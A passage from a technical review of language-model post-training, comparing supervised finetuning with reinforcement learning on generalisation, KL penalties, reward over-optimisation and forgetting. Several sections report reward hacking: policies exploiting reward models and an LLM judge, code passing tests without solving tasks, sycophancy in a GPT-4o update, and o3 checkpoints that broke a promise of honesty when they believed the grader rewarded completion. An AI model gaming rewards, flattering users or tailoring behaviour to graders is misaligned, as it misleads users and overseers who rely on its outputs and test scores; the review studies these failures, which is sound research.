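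Smaller models gained little from training on long reasoning and tended to copy its length without its useful patterns. The training also made models less safe, because they learned to justify answering harmful requests, for example by concluding that the answer was for educational purposes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always generalise well either. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models, each in one of five simulated environments, such as an online shop or a household, and tested them in the other four. Training the 3B model in the shop raised its score there from 15.3 to 87.9, but its scores elsewhere by an average of only 6.3 points. Training the 7B model in a grid world called BabyAI lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

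Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was much better than transfer to other environments. Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The model seems to have learned more about the shopping environment than about how to act in general.

Ren's results concern SFT and Xi's concern reinforcement learning, so these experiments don't rank the two methods. But they make it hard to argue that SFT always memorises or that reinforcement learning always generalises. Chu and colleagues' result is still good evidence that continued SFT on narrow examples can do serious damage that reinforcement learning avoids. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also explains the gap in terms of the data, and proposes closing it by filtering the SFT examples.

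### Why the model's own responses might help

The most common explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning is that it trains the model on its own responses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this on-policy learning in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, and call training on responses from elsewhere off-policy. On-policy training corrects what the model already does, while off-policy examples can teach it things it would rarely do by itself.

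*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, supports this explanation. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset could account for the gap by itself. The paper also reports that models trained on fixed comparisons became better than models trained on their own samples at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good responses.

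Swamy and colleagues find this explanation incomplete, because sampled responses add no new human judgements. They also question whether a model learns to recover from its mistakes, because it can't delete a token it has written. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length, since they can notice an error and correct it in later text.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether more samples alone help by nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the policy generated summaries, but the win rate barely changed.

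### Why judging might be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate their explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. Someone judging a route only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone producing one must know which way to turn at every junction. A few examples may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not a good navigator. Reinforcement learning can then use the judge to work out the route.

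For summaries, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several samples about as well as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. They then tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing, so their explanation predicts that scoring new samples won't help.

In one experiment, the model had to write two-word summaries. With this limit, training on its own samples improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. This result fits the explanation, but it also fits the idea that models learn from their own mistakes, because a two-word summary leaves almost no room for one mistake to lead to another.

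The other experiment separates these ideas better. The summaries kept their normal length, but their score depended on how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Training on the model's own samples did not raise the score, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

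Fresh samples are therefore not enough without a reward model that has learned something useful about them. But a good reward model can correct a policy's habits only if it scores responses that show them, so the two explanations probably describe parts of the same process.

### Learning from bad responses

Learning from bad responses explains another part of the results. In the *AlpacaFarm* simulation, DPO and Binary FeedME used the same pairs and generated no new responses. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one, while Binary FeedME trained only on the preferred one, and DPO's win rate was 10 points higher. The two losses differ in other ways, including DPO's use of a reference model, but the rejected responses are the most obvious source of the gain. Reward conditioning, which trained on the rejected responses but labelled them as bad, did worse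 than Binary FeedME, so labelling alone didn't help.

The same explanation can't account for the 10 to 12 point gap between the two runs by Swamy and colleagues, because both trained on rejected responses.

### Making supervised data more on-policy

If SFT does worse mainly because its examples don't resemble the model's own writing, changing the examples should help even if the loss stays the same. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) tried this in *Finetuning with Sampling* by repeatedly rewriting an expert's solution to make it more like what the model would produce, while keeping the information that makes it correct.

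Each step works as follows:

1. The algorithm proposes a rewrite of the current solution.
2. It rejects the rewrite if the final answer is wrong or, for factual material, if the facts have changed.
3. Otherwise, it compares the probabilities that the base model gives to the two versions. It always accepts a more likely rewrite, and sometimes accepts a less likely one.

In the simplest case, if a rewrite is one-tenth as likely as the current version, the algorithm accepts it 10% of the time. The full rule also corrects for how easily each version leads to the other. With enough steps, the results follow the same distribution a developer would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer. However, the algorithm can reach this distribution even on problems the model almost never solves.

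Reinforcement learning works poorly on problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight attempts at a time, more than 99% of the groups of eight contain no correct answer to reinforce. With SFT, the model can learn from an expert's solution straight away.

Karan and colleagues tested the method on scientific and mathematical reasoning and on open-ended expertise. They report that SFT on the rewritten solutions often generalised better than reinforcement learning and other strong on-policy methods. The training used no rejected responses and no learned reward model, so neither can explain the improvement over ordinary SFT. The rewriting needs extra computation and a reliable way to check that a solution is still correct, which is easy to write for a chemistry problem with a known answer but much harder when people disagree about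 which response is best.

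## Does the KL penalty prevent exploitation of the reward model?

Without a KL penalty, a policy can raise its score by writing nonsense, such as the "easily easily easily" text in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. Their policies wrote fluent text when trained with the penalty. But a policy can also exploit a reward with fluent text, and the same project produced two examples.

### Fluent text with the wrong aim

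Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using a KL penalty and 60,000 human labels for each task. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The policies had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

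Copying helped accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. They found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model, which paraphrased and often mixed up names. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had given them no instructions about copying.

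But accuracy doesn't fully explain the labelers' choices. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The researchers concluded that some labelers favored copied text as a shortcut, since checking whether a summary repeats the source is much quicker than judging its quality.

The penalty did little to stop this because the original model already copied sometimes, and a policy can do more of something the reference model already does while incurring only a small penalty. Before training, about 10% of the model's news summaries opened with the article's first three words, and afterwards 78% did. That shift requires a KL divergence of only about 1.25 nats, which reduces the reward by an eighth of a point at the β of 0.1 used for news. The original model's scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale.

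In the other example, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the reward reversed, the policy learned to write only such text, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

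In both cases the penalty kept the text close to what a language model would plausibly write, as intended. Because the penalty contains no information about what people want, it preserves a policy's fluency but doesn't prevent the policy from pursuing the wrong aims.

### Real quality as the policy drifts

A penalty could still help by stopping the policy before the reward model's errors do much damage. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops improving.

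Stiennon and colleagues looked for this point by training several summarisation policies against one reward model with different values of β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labelers' preference for them fell short of what the reward model predicted, and then declined. In the policies that drifted furthest, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

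The InstructGPT team also varied β. Labelers rated models best when β was about 0.01 or 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. A β of 2 keeps the policy so close to its starting point that it learns little. The poor result at 0 shows that the penalty helped in that training setup, but it doesn't show that the penalty was necessary, because a run without one might have done well if it had stopped earlier.

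### The formulas for over-optimisation

Measuring these curves with human labels is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

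The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(policy, initial policy), these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first and b is how strong the over-optimisation is. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it depends only on n, the number of samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

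The table uses made-up constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, to show the shapes:

| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 55 | Impractical | – | 1.48 |
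| 400 | Impractical | – | 0.02 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), which in this example is a KL of 6.25 nats. Reinforcement learning peaks at log d = a/b − 1, or about 55 nats, and by 400 nats it has lost nearly everything it gained. The real curves also showed reinforcement learning using far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise. A KL of 10 nats can therefore be excessive for best-of-n but modest for PPO, so a developer can't apply a safe limit for best-of-n to PPO.

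Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one didn't change the gold score at a given KL. It only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, so it worked like early stopping. The penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same KL, which widened the gap between the score the developer sees and the real one. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the initial model but doesn't improve the gold score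 it gets at a given distance.

### Why the score stops tracking quality

Random error in the reward model can't by itself produce these curves. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average are then only 1 point better on average, because noise accounts for half of the excess, but average quality still rises with the score.

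Quality falls only if the relationship between the reward model's score and quality changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then write answers longer than any in the training data. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen very long answers where short ones would have been better.

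*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats exploitation of the reward model as a mismatch problem, because the reward model is trained on the SFT model's responses but scores the policy's. If the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, even unlimited comparisons of SFT responses won't give the best fit for the policy's responses.

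Their remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals on the old comparisons, weighting each one by multiplying how much more likely its two responses have become. If each response is now twice as likely as it was under the SFT model, the comparison gets four times the weight. This needs no new labels, and it beat standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting adds no information about kinds of response that never appeared in the comparisons.

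The amount of feedback also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, KL ) )

where M is the number of comparisons. Optimising beyond a KL of about log M then brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much feedback buys about 40% more improvement.

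They tested the dependence on M with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They used best-of-n and reweighted existing samples to imitate KL-penalised training, but did not run reinforcement learning or use human labels.

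### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays very close to the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error size grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

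Suppose the reference model produces a response that the reward model overrates by at least t points with probability 1/t². We then train a policy that gives such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This adds about 10 points to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the cost in KL with the cost when errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

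| Size of error, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | About 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | About 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | About 500,000 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy gains its 10 points with almost no KL penalty by exploiting ever rarer and larger errors. In the last row, 99.99% of its responses are the same as before, so their average quality has not improved, although the training curve shows a 10-point gain. Raising β doesn't help, because the policy can still bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. With normally distributed errors, the same strategy incurs a prohibitively large penalty.

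Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty becomes arbitrarily good as the penalty weakens. Real errors are probably not independent of quality, as the length example suggests.

They then examined two open reward models. On text from Llama 2 7B Chat, Starling, the 7B model, gave scores that were approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Current reward models may therefore be safe from this failure. If so, the reason is the nature of their errors rather than the KL penalty, and future sources of reward may not be safe in the same way. A developer can also rule out the problem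 by capping the reward.

### Moving the reference and flattening the reward

If the penalty only decides when to stop, a better method would change where the policy goes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. They used GRPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge:

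| Win rate against human-written summaries | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers could not match the results of resets by lowering β, although in theory resets only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so three rounds have the same target as a fixed reference with β one-third as large. DPO and training on fresh samples also share a theoretical optimum but gave different models in practice.

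Their explanation depends on how sharply the reward changes near the policy. At a sharp peak, a small change to the policy lowers the reward a lot. True quality probably doesn't vary so abruptly between similar responses, so a sharp peak is a sign that the reward model is wrong there. In the runs with resets, the gradient grew at the start of each round and then shrank. As it shrank, the policy moved to flatter regions and the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences better.

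Gradient regularisation aims for flat regions directly by maximising

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

with no KL penalty at all. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preferences and judging the results, a 3B Qwen model won 44.2% of comparisons with reference responses after training with no regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. The method has an obvious weakness, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model can be wrong over a broad, flat region, and the method might then favour the error.

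Another approach modifies the reward to account for uncertainty in it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagine an adversary that can alter the scores by a limited amount. They train the policy to fall as little as possible short of the best policy under the altered scores. In practice, this adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives, so the policy spreads its probability over more responses. Its peak gold score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The more familiar method of maximising the worst-case reward reached only 0.79.

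### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues name the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo among those that omit the KL penalty when a rule supplies the reward, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Their own experiment on school mathematics problems helps explain the choice. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with rewards for correctness and formatting. In one version, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5B language model judged correctness, and it could see the correct answer. The table gives the share of test problems that each trained model actually solved:

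| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the judge provided the reward and there was no penalty, the larger model lost almost all its abilities while its score from the judge rose sharply. It had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of this. When the program provided the reward, the penalty did not help the 1.5B model and made the 0.5B model 8 points worse, because there was much less to exploit and the model needed to move far from its starting point.

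A checkable reward also changes the trade-off of using a KL penalty. It stays accurate as the policy's style drifts, and it is usually bounded, which rules out the failure caused by heavy-tailed reward errors. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can also hinder a long run meant to teach the model to reason in ways it rarely did before.

But a checkable reward can still miss what the developer wants. In the same experiments, the small model trained without regularisation focused on the easy formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. On harder mathematics, a 1.5B model kept improving on the easiest problems after its first 250 steps, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. In programming, a policy can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A KL penalty would not reliably prevent this, because ordinary code also contains special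 cases and fixed return values.

### When the raters are wrong

The over-optimisation curves discussed so far concern a reward model that fails to match its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels may also fail to match what people want, which their experiments leave out because the gold model is right by definition. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

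Stiennon and colleagues ran a test that separates the two kinds of error. They had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people and the reward model to choose between the versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the 6.7B reward model 62.6%. The 14-point difference is the reward model's own bias towards length. The cases that people missed are the other kind of error, because a perfect copy of their judgement would miss them too.

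More comparisons and larger reward models reduce the first kind of error but not the second. They can make the second worse, since a more accurate reward model would have better captured the labelers' preference for copied summaries. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the copying problem mainly by training and monitoring their labelers more closely.

The best-known rater error is favoring sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising a poor plan or giving up a correct answer when the user objects. People often rate such replies highly, so a reward model trained on their ratings will also score them highly.

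In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements.

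A KL penalty is a poor defence against sycophancy for the same reason that it failed to prevent copying. Base models and SFT models already agree with users and compliment them quite often. If a tenth of the reference model's replies are flattering, a policy that flatters every time has a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from it, and at InstructGPT's β the penalty is 0.05 points of reward.

### Models that learn to please the grader

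A policy may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide it, which is a more general strategy than any particular exploit. Such a policy behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right things, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the strategy.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by finetuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims about the grader. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. A model that aims only to do what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. They put the claims in training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

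They applied this to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. In one coding test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

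The later model's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, it also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. Training a model to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

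Højmark and colleagues worry about these results because a good score on an alignment test would then show only that the model had guessed what the test rewards. The results come from checkpoints without safety training, so they aren't evidence of how the released o3 behaved.

A KL penalty can't detect this kind of learning directly, because it compares only the probabilities of responses. Two models that assign the same probabilities to responses on the training prompts have the same KL from the reference model, even if one is following its instructions and the other is producing whatever the grader rewards. Their responses differ only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

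### How far supervised finetuning shares these failures

Supervised finetuning on feedback avoids the crudest failure, in which the model learns to produce strings of disconnected words. If people wrote the training examples, or a filter selected them from an SFT model's samples, the examples are already fluent, so the model learns to imitate fluent text.

Supervised finetuning is not protected from errors in the reward model when that model selects the examples, as in best-of-n finetuning. A single round is fairly safe, because choosing the best of 32 samples gives a KL of only about 2.5 nats, but repeated rounds remove that limit.

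A supervised loss on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still followed the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

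Strict filtering is also vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects responses that are no better than average. Nearly every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of an error. A moderate threshold or a rating scale that stops at 7 avoids this.

Rater errors affect both methods, but a single round of imitation amplifies flattery and confident false claims less than reinforcement learning can. Supervised finetuning on human-written text also gives a model little incentive to consider a grader. Repeated selection by the same grader restores some of that incentive, because whatever the grader prefers goes into the next dataset.

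If the researchers had used the reversed reward to select examples for supervised finetuning, they could have read the examples and seen the explicit text before training. Reading the examples would have helped less with the copied summaries, because the labelers had read those too and liked them.

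## How much of the base model's knowledge and variety survives?

Finetuning can damage what a language model already knows. It can also leave the knowledge intact but make the model give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers measure lost knowledge by testing the model on tasks outside its training data, and lost variety by sampling many responses to one prompt and comparing them. A training method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

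### InstructGPT's alignment tax

PPO made the InstructGPT models more helpful but lowered their scores on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would give people a reason to prefer unaligned models. These are the scores of the 175B models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
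| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible ending | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO lost 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation, even though its objective included a KL penalty. PPO-ptx, which added pretraining text to the updates, recovered most of the losses and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It did less well without worked examples in the prompt, scoring 59.9 on SQuAD against GPT-3's 64.3, and 15.2 on DROP against 27.5.

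Some of PPO's drop in benchmark scores may reflect a change in how the model words its answers rather than lost knowledge. SQuAD scores an answer by its word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1763" scores only 0.25. The score on HellaSwag, which requires no writing, fell by just three points.

Adding a suitable amount of pretraining text reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP with little loss of reward. The researchers also tried raising β on the 1.3B model without the pretraining term, going as high as 2, which is 100 times the usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on both tests still didn't fully recover. Measuring drift from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results.

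The likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts. Questions about a supplied passage made up 2.6% of those prompts, so a policy could get much worse at reading comprehension with little effect on the penalty. The pretraining term covers a far wider range of text, but it did not fully protect reading comprehension. When the researchers doubled the 1.3B model's training length, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

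### Forgetting on tasks with checkable answers

PPO without pretraining text did worse than SFT on three of the four tests in the table. But in 2025, two teams using newer models and automatically checked answers found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, and rewarded GRPO only for success, with no KL penalty. Because a model that learns more might also forget more, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As GRPO improved the language model at a new task, its performance on six general tests hardly changed.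 SFT improved the new task only with substantial forgetting. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the general tests.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks, competition mathematics and safety. Their SFT examples were correct responses from a 70B Llama model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes in percentage points were:

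| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even when trained for more epochs.

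Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary conversation. Before training on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4. After training, it won 42.0% with GRPO and none with SFT. The SFT model had probably not lost everything it knew, since a model that treated every message as an arithmetic puzzle would also win none.

The difference in rewards may explain why InstructGPT's PPO model forgot so much more. A program that checks an answer gives the same reward whatever the wording, so the policy can keep most of its original behavior. A reward model trained on human preferences also rewards changes in length, tone and format, which affect nearly every response. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that RL causes little forgetting on checkable tasks, but they don't show that the same is true of RLHF with a learned reward.

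### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point. They measure this as KL(starting model, finetuned model) on prompts from the new task, so a developer doesn't need data from old tasks to calculate it.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it further on the digits, accepting any answer if it and the digit shown were both odd or both even, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. The size of the changes to its parameters explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

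When a question has several correct answers, a model can become fully accurate in different ways, some of which keep it much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, using style A with probability 0.40 and styles B and C with probability 0.05 each. If we discard the wrong answers and keep the rest in proportion, the new probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. KL(new model, starting model) is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no always-correct policy can be closer. A model that perfectly imitated an expert who always uses style B would be equally accurate, but its KL would be ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

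SFT can therefore cause very little forgetting if the developer chooses the right examples. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which always-correct labels were closest to the starting network's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The ideal examples are harder to calculate for a language model, but training it on its own responses tends to keep it close to where it started.

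Other experiments support this explanation. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with training the model to imitate its own correct responses, which were resampled throughout training. Both methods caused little forgetting, although only GRPO penalised wrong answers. SFT and a loss on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers both caused much more. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to how much the models forgot, except when they trained Llama models to follow precise instructions.

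However, distance from the starting model doesn't account for all forgetting. Across the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between the two was 0.52. One Qwen model moved 9.2 nats and lost 11.9 points on other tasks, while another version moved 3.0 nats and lost 14.0. In their simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the starting model did.

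*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that imitation can cause errors even when every example is correct. Suppose a model answers with whichever of "yes", "yeah", "no" and "nope" has the highest score. On an old question whose answer is no, both negative words score 1.2 and both positive words score 1.0. Training on new examples then makes the model prefer "yes" to "yeah", which changes their scores on the old question to 1.5 and 0.5. The positive words still average 1.0, but "yes" now has the highest score, so the model gets the old question wrong.

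Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes this kind of forgetting in a simple classifier when the examples favor particular wordings more strongly for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning avoids it because "yes" and "yeah" earn the same reward. But their proof assumes the model starts with no preference between styles, which isn't true of real language models.

### Training on fresh responses without reinforcement learning

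If the source of the responses matters most, SFT on the model's own responses should cause less forgetting. Chen and colleagues first tried the simplest version of this, sampling up to five correct responses per prompt from the starting model and finetuning it on them for two epochs.

In theory, this method aims for the closest policy that is always correct, but it caused severe forgetting. After training on general knowledge, a 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. One possible reason is that five responses are too few to represent the model's distribution, so the model learns their exact wording. The responses also become outdated as soon as training changes the model.

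Generating new responses at the start of each epoch worked much better. With this change, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy, with little or no forgetting. Finetuning on responses saved from a GRPO run also reduced forgetting. SFT can therefore provide most of reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting without its need to sample new responses at every step.

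Many published models were trained without such precautions. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 finetuned models with the models they were finetuned from. Sixteen were popular mathematics and coding models from Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in meals. General abilities fell by 33.2 points on average, and one nutrition model responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

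The losses aren't inevitable, since Ren and colleagues saw other skills recover when they continued SFT on long reasoning. Tang and colleagues propose a remedy for models that have already lost abilities, in which the finetuned model answers first and the original model reads that answer before writing its own. This kept 92.0% of the gains from finetuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability, but it requires running both models for every query.

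### The narrow answers of text-davinci-002

Researchers blamed RLHF for the narrow range of text-davinci-002's answers, which they called mode collapse, until they learned that OpenAI had trained the model with supervised finetuning. This did not rule out RLHF as a cause, because models trained with RLHF had shown similar behaviour, and text-davinci-002 may have learned it from them. Selecting training examples that labelers had given top scores could also have narrowed the answers by itself, if those examples were very similar.

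OpenAI's own measurements show that SFT can make a model less varied without any help from RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models pairs of nearly identical sentences to test for social bias, and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. The measure is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when the model is certain of one sentence:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
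|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupations (Winogender) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

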